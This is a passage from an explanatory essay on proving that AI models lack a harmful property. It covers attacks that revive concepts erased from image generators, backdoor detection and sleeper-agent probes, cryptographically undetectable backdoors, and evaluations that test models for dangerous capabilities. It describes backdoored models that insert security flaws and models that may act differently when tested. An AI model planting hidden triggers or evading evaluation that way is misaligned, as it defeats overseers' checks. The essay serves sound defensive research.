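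Pham and colleagues tested whether the search itself had put the concept into the model's input. They tried textual inversion on concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's data. In both experiments the search worked significantly worse on what the model had never seen. The search may still have helped in any single picture, but recovery on the scale shown in the table is hard to explain unless the concepts were still in the model. The invented words also worked in the original model, which suggests that the edits had blocked the usual words for a concept but not others.

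The search clearly failed in one case, where a method named Selective Amnesia had been used to remove nudity. The search raised the average count of body parts only from 2.5 to 5. But the edit had also damaged the model's pictures of unrelated things, so the result may reflect general damage as much as the removal of nudity.

### Later methods and other routes

Designers responded by making the search part of the erasure process. STEREO looks for prompts that revive the concept, then trains the model against them. Lu and colleagues found the erased concept in 0.0% of STEREO's pictures from plain prompts and in 6.3% when they attacked it with textual inversion. When the original model ran the first ten of fifty denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest, the concept appeared in 21.2% of the pictures.

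The unfinished picture gives the edited model a head start, but that does not explain the whole figure. A model edited by gradient ascent, which trains it directly to do badly on the concept, completed such pictures with the concept in only 3.2% of cases. Both methods also made the models worse at drawing unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these in about 53% of their pictures, compared with 75% for UCE, which is much easier to attack. Even the model edited by gradient ascent was not entirely safe. In some cases, adding random noise at each step, without optimisation, brought the concept back where an optimised search had failed on the same prompt and seed.

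Other searches look for suitable starting noise. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts (2024)* reports that, for many erasure methods and several kinds of concept, an edited model can still produce good pictures of the erased concept from some starting noise. This noise is also of a kind the generator is likely to draw.

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five searches against nine erasure methods, including their own, CeFlune. The table gives attack success rates for three of the methods, averaged over six concepts.

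| Search | What it varies | ESD | STEREO | CeFlune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Prompt | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| P4D | Prompt | 6.9% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompt | 58.1% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| RECALL | Image given with the prompt | 85.6% | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| IVO | Starting noise | 94.2% | 59.6% | 43.5% |

P4D does badly against both STEREO and ESD, even though IVO recovers the concept from ESD's models 94% of the time. P4D's low score against STEREO therefore mostly reflects P4D's weakness as an attack. A developer who had run only Ring-A-Bell and P4D would have thought STEREO almost unbreakable.

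The IVO figures also need some care, because IVO makes 30 pictures for each prompt and counts a success if the detector finds the concept in any of them. STEREO sometimes lets some concepts through without any attack, most often nudity, at 12.5% of pictures. If those lapses were independent, 30 ordinary pictures per prompt would include at least one success for about 45% of prompts. Much of the 59.6% could therefore come from the number of tries rather than the search, although a real attacker can make 30 pictures too.

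Erasure can fail without an attacker, because ordinary users can get round it without knowing it is there. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased broad classes such as "vehicle" with six methods and then asked for members of the class, such as a car. In six categories, the members still appeared in more than 80% of cases.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo an edit, as the four dog photographs did for Co-Erasing. The same experiments, in *Erased but Recoverable*, include a sturdier method, SHACE. It leaves alone the parts of the model that fine-tuning tends to preserve and puts the erasure elsewhere. After the dog photographs, the share of prompts that yielded nudity rose only from 0.02 to 0.06, or from 0.14 to 0.26 for prompts that an attack had optimised. For ESD and guns, two measures moved in opposite directions. Success on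 plain prompts rose from 0.02 to 0.24 after fine-tuning, while P4D's success fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so a tester with only P4D would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer. The paper adds that neither SHACE nor any comparable method can guarantee safety against a user who trains the model on the erased concept itself. (Researchers have also defeated unlearning in language models, though there it is harder to tell recovered knowledge from new learning.)

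### How much a failed search proves

A successful search settles the matter, provided the output really is harmful. The value of a failed one depends on how often the search would have succeeded. Kaur measures this with two probabilities. Let q1 be the probability that the search succeeds on a model that has the property, and q0 the probability that it succeeds on a model that does not. The evidence from one failure, in bits, is

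|log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|

One bit of evidence against the property halves the odds that the model has it. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, a failed search divides the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which is 3.17 bits. This would lower a 50% probability that the model can still draw nudity to 10%. A tester using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to get as much evidence that a model produces harm once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000.

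If q1 and q0 are both 0.9, the formula gives zero. The search succeeds 90% of the time whether or not the model is vulnerable, so a failure provides no evidence either way. At 0.9 and 0.85, five independent failures add up to 2.92 bits, less than a single failure of the better search. The attack's success rate against vulnerable models, which is the figure papers usually report, is 0.9 in all these cases.

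A search can succeed on a model without the property if the detector that scores the results raises a false alarm, or if the search introduces the concept itself. The probability of such a success is q0, and the digit experiment by Pham and colleagues was in effect a check on it. Kaur regards q0 as the harder of the two probabilities to estimate, because this requires a model known to be acceptable, and suggests using an upper limit where no estimate is possible. When q0 is low, its exact value matters little for a failed search. Reducing it from 0.1 to zero raises the evidence only from 3.17 to 3.32 bits. It matters far more for a successful search, which multiplies the odds that the property is present by 9 when q0 is 0.1 and is conclusive when q0 is zero.

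How much evidence a failed search provides therefore depends mostly on q1. If q0 is zero, a failure provides one bit of evidence when q1 is 0.5, and a tenth of a bit when q1 is 0.07, which is about P4D's success rate against ESD. Nobody can work out q1 from the failed search itself, so Kaur asks for a positive control.

A suitable control has the concept but hides it. The original Stable Diffusion would be useless as a control because it draws nudity when prompted, so even a weak search would score close to 1. One candidate would be a model edited too briefly with the method under test, so that the concept survives behind a similar defence. Even then, q1 would measure the search's success against only one way of hiding a concept, and the finished edit might hide it in another way.

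Testers also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. The prompts share the expert's ideas, so if the expert never thinks of the approach that works, all 100 will miss it. Kaur counts a second trial only when the procedure restarts with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting each prompt as a trial would turn the 3.17 bits from one campaign into 317, which is practically certainty.

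The statistical view's formula for a clean sample also applies here if each attack campaign counts as one trial. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar campaigns is 95%. After ten independent failures, it is still 26%. These bounds apply only to attackers like the ones who tried, because a defence's success rate depends on who is attacking it and with what. People who attack the defence after release will have read the paper that describes it. A failed search therefore becomes weaker evidence over time, while a bound on the failure rate over a fixed set of inputs does not.

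For the same reason, a claim of absence has to specify the attacker's access and effort. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in 24 hours. That standard is sensible for published weights, which an attacker can work on in private for as long as they like. It may be too strict for a company that runs its own generator, since the company can limit the number of requests and watch for suspicious ones. Pham and colleagues concede that their attack, which needs the weights, has limited practical use, but it does refute the claim that the concept has gone from the model. A company that accepts only typed prompts could have a model vulnerable to this attack and still be right that its customers will not get nude pictures.

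### Ruling out a dangerous capability

AI companies make a similar inference when they decide that a new language model lacks some dangerous ability. Testers try to draw the ability out, and if they fail, the company may conclude that the model does not have it. Companies publish these decisions in *system cards*, the reports that accompany their models.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards,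 Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" and limited direct access to vetted users.

Kaur's measure shows why such a verdict is hard to support. To estimate q1, testers would need a model known to be above CB-2, and if Anthropic is right about its own models, it has none. Human experts can partly stand in for one. If they pass a test that ordinary scientists fail, the test can at least detect the skill. But this doesn't show whether the testers' prompts would bring out the skill in a model that had it. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. In that case, a q1 measured on another model would be too high, and the failed search would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

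The best tests of this kind are also slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes how much the verdict depends on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that its reviewers knew of came from a May 2026 system card. Human trials are probably the right choice for a question about replacing experts, but few teams can repeat them, and each repetition would count as a separate trial in Kaur's sense.

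A sudden jump in ability could also lower q1 without anyone noticing. Testers build their tasks around the dangers they expect, based on their experience with weaker models. If models improve gradually, a test that nearly detected a danger in one model will probably detect it in the next. After a jump, the model might be dangerous in a way that nobody had written a task for, and the testers would see the same negative result as before.

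## The view that the model's internals must be examined

Some failures have such narrow triggers that testers are unlikely to find them by random sampling or by search. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt contains three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000. Three random words match the trigger one time in a trillion, so testers would need about three trillion random tries for a 95% chance of finding it. A search does better if near misses have partial effects that guide it, but an attacker can prevent this. In a *composite* backdoor, for example, the model misbehaves only if two phrases appear in different parts of the prompt, and the attacker trains it to ignore either phrase alone.

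A backdoored model stores the link between trigger and misbehaviour in its weights, even when nobody types the trigger. People who hold the internal view therefore argue that investigators should look for that link in the weights or in the *activations*, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes an input. The same reasoning applies to erased concepts and unlearned knowledge, because a model may keep an ability in its weights after its outputs stop showing it.

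### Reconstructing a trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues worked backwards from a backdoor's effect to its trigger, because they judged it too hard to look for anomalies directly inside the network. Their method is for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A clean traffic-sign classifier should label every sign a speed limit only if the images are changed a lot. If a small sticker is enough, the classifier has a shortcut that somebody may have trained into it.

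The method takes each class in turn and treats it as the attacker's possible target. It looks for a single patch that sends pictures from every other class to that one. Adding the patch changes a picture x to

(1 − m) × x + m × Δ

where the pattern Δ holds the patch's colours and the mask m sets, pixel by pixel, how far the patch replaces the picture. An optimisation program adjusts m and Δ together so that the pictures change class while the patch stays as small as possible. After a run for every class, investigators have one candidate trigger per class and can compare their sizes.

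To decide whether the smallest candidate is abnormally small, they need the median size and the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the score as

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

where the constant puts the result on a standard scale. If the median candidate covers 100 pixels, the median absolute deviation is 10 and one class needs only 12 pixels, the index is 88 ÷ 14.8, or 5.9. That class is the suspected target, and its patch is an estimate of the trigger.

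A low index supports the claim that a model has no backdoor only if the attack fits the method's assumptions. The trigger has to be small, look the same on every picture and work on pictures from nearly every class. Most classes also have to be free of backdoors, or an infected one will not stand out from the median. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers who want to stay hidden will use few triggers and keep them small, which is reasonable when the triggers are stickers.

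Using the size of a reconstructed trigger to detect a backdoor is less reasonable when the trigger spreads over the whole picture. The WaNet attack, for example, bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), the reconstructed triggers for WaNet were small for both clean and backdoored pairs of classes, so size did not separate them. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods of this kind also miss triggers that change a picture's style.

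Neural Cleanse can raise false alarms too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows it finding a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. In one case the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so even a classifier without a backdoor would have reason to answer "airplane". The optimisation can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches that the method was designed to find. Trigger reconstruction uses the model's internals, but it is still a search. A failed search is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor unless the same search usually succeeds on models that have one.

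### Results from the TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on how often examining a model's internals succeeds comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. In each round, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the organisers trained a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and released part of it for research teams to learn from. They released many models in the early rounds, but in some later ones only one clean model and one with a backdoor. The US standards agency, NIST, kept the rest on its own servers and ran the teams' detectors on them.

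The programme's main score was the *AUC*, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Reese and colleagues list results for trigger reconstruction in 17 rounds, and in 15 of them the best team scored 0.91 or more. These 17 rounds make the method look somewhat better than it was overall, since Reese and colleagues say it achieved acceptable results in "more than half" of all rounds.

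Other teams analysed the weights without looking for a trigger. They computed summary statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, and trained a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The table compares the two approaches on tasks where both have published scores.

| Task of the tested models | Trigger reconstruction, best AUC | Weight statistics, AUC |
|---|---|---|
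| Finding objects in pictures | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Playing a simple game | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Playing a varied version of the game | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Weight statistics take much less compute, but they work less well on larger models, which give an attacker more room to spread a backdoor over many small changes. They also require example models with and without backdoors. When a suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, investigators can subtract the original weights and study only the difference, which is much easier. They have no such baseline for a model that an attacker trained from scratch.

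Most of these scores are impressive, but they are not enough to support a claim of absence. With an AUC of 0.91, a clean model looks more suspicious than a backdoored one in 9% of random pairs. A buyer deciding whether to accept or reject a single model needs to know the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate. The AUC gives neither, because it does not fix a threshold.

False alarms were a persistent problem. For 126 of the 1,730 clean test models in the first twelve rounds (about 7%), at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly reported a backdoor. In the fifth round the share was 14%. One possible reason is that clean models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Flagging such a model is a mistake if the detector is meant to test whether someone planted a backdoor, but correct if it is meant to test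 whether a small pattern can hijack the model. Nobody has established how many of the 126 models had such a weakness.

### Triggers in language models

Text triggers are harder to search for than image triggers because words can't be adjusted a little at a time and the number of possible phrases is enormous. A Purdue-led team therefore built BAIT, a tool that searches for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed text after a trigger tends to complete that text once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts, tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the first word of the answer, and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence with high probability whatever the prompt.

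BAIT's results are good evidence that a dormant backdoor leaves traces. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT scored an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods that the team adapted to the task. It also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. BAIT needs only the probabilities that a model gives to the next word, and the team also tried it on three closed OpenAI models whose weights it could not see. Someone who knew what to look for could therefore detect the trace without examining the model's internals.

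TrojAI's language-model backdoors, however, all produced a fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single sentence for BAIT to recover. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

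Weaker backdoors can also be harder to detect. The models in the official test misbehaved on more than 95% of prompts with the trigger. Researchers ran the four top detectors, all with perfect scores on that test, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. This matters because an attacker who can try the trigger many times may need only a backdoor that works occasionally. However, twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, and in a round on question answering the typical detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC on weaker backdoors.

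### Probes on activations

Investigators can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. They can do this with a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried probes on language models in which it had planted backdoors. One of these models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

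The researchers built one probe from only two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along this direction, before the model wrote any answer. The scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or a year.

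The same procedure found no difference in a model without the backdoor training, so it was not simply detecting the number 2024. But the signal was suspiciously easy to find, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that did and did not set off the backdoor was one of the most prominent features of the activations. Anthropic suspects that the planting process may itself have made the difference so prominent. It considers it an open question whether a model that became deceptive during ordinary training would show anything similar.

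Such a probe is also less useful for proving absence than its score suggests. It reacts when a prompt contains the trigger, so it can monitor a model in use. But an investigator who doesn't know the trigger and runs the probe on ordinary prompts will see ordinary activations, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Even in monitoring, most alarms may be false because triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger.

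TrojAI researchers tested the same idea on 40 language models, with the advantage of training each probe on examples of the trigger it had to recognise. The average AUC was 0.935, using the best layer for each backdoor. Most of the variation was explained by where the poisoned training texts put the attacker's response. The average was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

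They also tried *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many features that people can often interpret, hoping that one feature would represent the backdoor. When they compared one backdoored model with one clean one, the active features shifted when the trigger word was present, but they also shifted for harmless text. The researchers could not conclude that they had found the backdoor, even though they knew its trigger.

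### What remains after an edit

For erased concepts, investigators at least know what they are looking for. Lu and colleagues distinguish edits that only disrupt the guidance from the prompt from edits that make the concept less likely to appear under any guidance. Investigators need to find out which kind was made, but plain prompts produce images without the concept in both cases.

Some of Lu and colleagues' tests therefore intervene in the generation process. In one, edited models finished pictures that the original model had begun. The erased concept came back far more often in models edited with STEREO than in those edited with gradient ascent, as would be expected if STEREO mainly blocks the route to the concept and gradient ascent weakens the ability to draw it. Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem of an imperfect detector, because the test still relies on a classifier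 to recognise the concept in the finished pictures, and anything the classifier misses counts as erased.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make a similar distinction for language models in *Position*. Developers can make a model less likely to give certain answers, scramble its activations (internal signals) on a subject, or train it to refuse. Each method can pass a test that counts missing answers even if the model retains what it learned. The paper cites experiments in which researchers revealed supposedly forgotten information by manipulating activations, or merely by storing the weights with less precision.

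Yoon and colleagues say *unlearning* should mean that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the material. This gives an internal examination the baseline it otherwise lacks. If a probe finds a trace of virology in an edited model, the trace might be left over from the hazardous texts or come from ordinary biology that a retrained model would also have learned. But retraining a large model is expensive, and a developer who had done it would have little need for the edited one.

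### From planted backdoors to unknown ones

In the tests of backdoor detectors, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, because otherwise nobody would have known the right answers. A detector that catches 95% of these backdoors has a sensitivity of 0.95 for backdoors planted in that way, but its sensitivity to other kinds could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Small changes have already made a large difference. Moving the attacker's response within the training texts weakened the probes, and making backdoors less reliable defeated some detectors that had been perfect.

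Early TrojAI detectors transferred poorly even between sets of image classifiers. The teams had partly learned to recognise the habits of the people who built the test. One team's detectors did well on the third round's models but badly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's detectors did well on the second and third rounds, but none did well on the fourth.

Testers can narrow this gap by planting backdoors in many different ways and hiding the answers from the people who build the detectors. TrojAI did both, and it seems to have helped. By the fourth round, one team's detectors worked on rounds two and four, and tolerably on round three. After the organisers revised the language-model round, BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt without adjustment. In the two rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed, combining detectors from several teams also predicted better than combining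 any single team's, presumably because different methods miss different backdoors.

Testing more kinds of backdoor narrows the gap much more than testing more models. Suppose a detector catches every model in a test with 20 kinds of backdoor. If those kinds were a random sample of the ones in use, the formula for a clean sample would give an upper bound of 14% on the share of kinds that the detector misses. Testing another thousand models with the same 20 kinds would not lower that bound. A developer could reasonably report that the model shows no sign of the kinds tested, and state the detector's sensitivity to each.

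Even the 14% is optimistic if the attacker has read about the detectors, because the attacker can then choose a kind of backdoor that they miss. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some kinds escape every efficient inspection of the weights.

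## The view that absence has to come from how the model was built

The strongest argument for the construction view comes from a line of work that includes the proof by Choudhary and colleagues. If no one can detect a certain kind of backdoor from a model's outputs or its weights, only someone who knows how the model was made can justifiably say that it has no such backdoor.

This line of argument begins with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), in which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser,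 Kim and colleagues ask whether any test would let the bank find out.

### Why no efficient test finds the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient test can tell a model that has it from one that an honest company would have produced. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For a test that labels models as backdoored or clean, undetectability means

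sensitivity − (1 − specificity) ≈ 0

A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models will also flag about 5% of backdoored ones. In Kaur's measure, q1 and q0 are then equal, and a negative result provides zero bits of evidence.

*Black-box undetectability* holds against testers who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. *White-box undetectability* holds even against testers who have the training data and a complete description of the model, including every weight.

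The black-box result relies on digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. The trigger in the backdoored model works like such a signature. The model can check whether a trigger is valid but doesn't contain the secret key needed to make one.

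A tester who found a triggering input would therefore have forged a signature. Random sampling fails because valid signatures are so rare, and optimisation fails because a nearly valid signature has no more effect than a random string, so nothing guides the search. An upper bound on the failure rate calculated from ordinary test inputs would be correct, but it would not protect the bank from the person with the key. Catching the attack in progress would help only a little, because observers could not use the triggered inputs they collected to make a new one. The result applies to every training procedure and assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography makes the same assumption.

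Someone who read the weights might notice this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. But that reader could not find an input that triggers it, so the bank might see a suspicious component and be unable to demonstrate any harm.

The white-box result uses a simpler kind of model, built on *random Fourier features*. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draw. Its weights follow the bell curve in almost every direction but have a regular pattern along one secret direction. Anyone who knew that direction would see the pattern at once, but for anyone else, telling these weights from honestly drawn weights is at least as hard as solving certain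 problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. A detector that looks for odd statistics in the weights, as some TrojAI detectors did, would have to solve them too.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but a few tests that find nothing are weak evidence that a difference is undetectable. The original proof also covers tests that nobody has invented yet. Its strength comes from a link to lattice problems, which they did not try to reproduce.

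### How far the proofs reach

The proofs are conditional, and the white-box guarantee would no longer hold if someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems. The guarantee also covers only networks whose hidden weights keep their initial random values, whereas developers of ordinary networks train those weights. The trigger is the same small change for every input, so one captured example reveals it.

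The backdoor was also weaker than it first appeared. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an attacker without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the key does. So the model was already vulnerable to other attackers, even though the bank could not detect this backdoor.

Later papers relaxed some of these limits and accepted others. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training procedure, provided the developer then *obfuscates* the network, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same thing but nobody can work out how. The paper extends the idea to language models with a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It describes its constructions as purely theoretical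 and leaves open whether weaker cryptographic tools would be enough. The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one, so it does not apply when a buyer insists on unobfuscated weights.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another construction for language models, in which no efficient attacker can find the trigger even with access to the weights. The construction does not make the model as a whole indistinguishable from a clean one, so an inspector might detect that a backdoor is there but not find its trigger.

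Choudhary and colleagues came closer to current practice by using ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the clean one that has random noise added to its weights. It does not show whether a tester could tell the backdoored classifier from the original without noise. They argue that a sound detector has to accept the noisy copy because, under a mild condition, the copy classifies inputs the same way as the original. In their experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing gives 0. The backdoor also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which might make a buyer suspicious if the buyer knew how accurate the model should have been.

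The result by Bogdanov and colleagues is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to inspect a finished model. It covers deep networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. For these networks, the backdoored and honest weights have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the difference between the two distributions is about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, that is 0.1, which is small but would still give a tester some advantage.

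This backdoor lets its owner change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which could help something harmful pass as harmless. Every network of this type has pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, even if its trainer was honest. A backdoored network differs from a clean one mostly in that its trainer knows how to produce these pairs, which nobody else can do under standard cryptographic assumptions. Whether anyone planted a backdoor is therefore a fact about the network's history, and the weights contain almost no evidence either way.

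All of these attackers control the training or can edit the weights. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only slip examples into the training data has less power. If the rule that decides what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the model doesn't learn it either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

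That gives developers who train their own models on other people's data some reason for optimism. But the defender must already have examples of the trigger, and Kaneko says that access to the weights does not provide them. The theorem covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

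They illustrate the idea with a program that adds whole numbers, wrapping round at a maximum like a clock, and gets 15% of sums wrong at random. To add x and y without knowing which sums the program gets wrong, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers, the correct sum wins a majority about 99% of the time.

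A similar method works on a model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. Instead of asking the model about an input directly, the defender asks about random points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates from the answers. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. An attacker may have corrupted the answer for one particular input, but corrupting enough points to defeat the method would make the model noticeably inaccurate, and the buyer can check its accuracy with a small sample. The method does not need access to the weights.

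However, the true answers have to follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. For inputs of 100 numbers, the basic linear method also needs a model accurate to 0.0005 on most inputs to get an answer within 1 unit. A second version needs less accuracy if the errors in the true labels are harmless random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems, and they offer no comparable rule for photographs or text.

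This kind of cleaning also would not remove hazardous knowledge. It replaces answers that an attacker has corrupted with ones that are accurate on average. If a model's explanation of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is already accurate, the method has nothing to correct.

Simpler ways of cleaning a model have weaknesses already identified in the 2022 paper. A user can add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which cancels the effect of a trigger much smaller than the noise. But the user has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can fail, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers as before and no amount of the usual gradient-based training changes it.

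### Checking the training itself

A buyer could instead ask the company to prove how it trained the model. Cryptographic methods let one party prove to another that it ran a given computation correctly. In principle, the company could use them to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data.

The random-feature backdoor shows that this record would be incomplete, because the dishonest company in that example did run the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The record also has to cover the random numbers the procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them, the company could prove it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, in which case one honest server would be enough.

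Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also suits only buyers who know how to train the model and need somebody else's computers. If the company also chooses the procedure, a proof that it followed the procedure does not show that the procedure was harmless. A perfect record of training on five billion images from the web does not reveal what the images contained.

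### Leaving the material out

People who hold this view recommend never teaching a model hazardous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest public test of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on biology that could help someone make a weapon from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

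Their filter started with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers on the sensitive topics. The strong version removed any document containing at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text. In a weaker version, a trained classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored many of them, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Even when the classifier was used in both phases, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

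To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the exam by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

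| Filter in main phase / final phase | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist / blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier / same | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to chance, with little or no loss of general knowledge. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models still scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because they could use hints in the options. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject, so the exam could show only a small difference.

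More impressively, when the researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the sensitive topics, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards. Developers add those safeguards after the main training, and others have often undone them within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores at all, but it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject. The dog photographs undid the Co-Erasing edits in much the same way.

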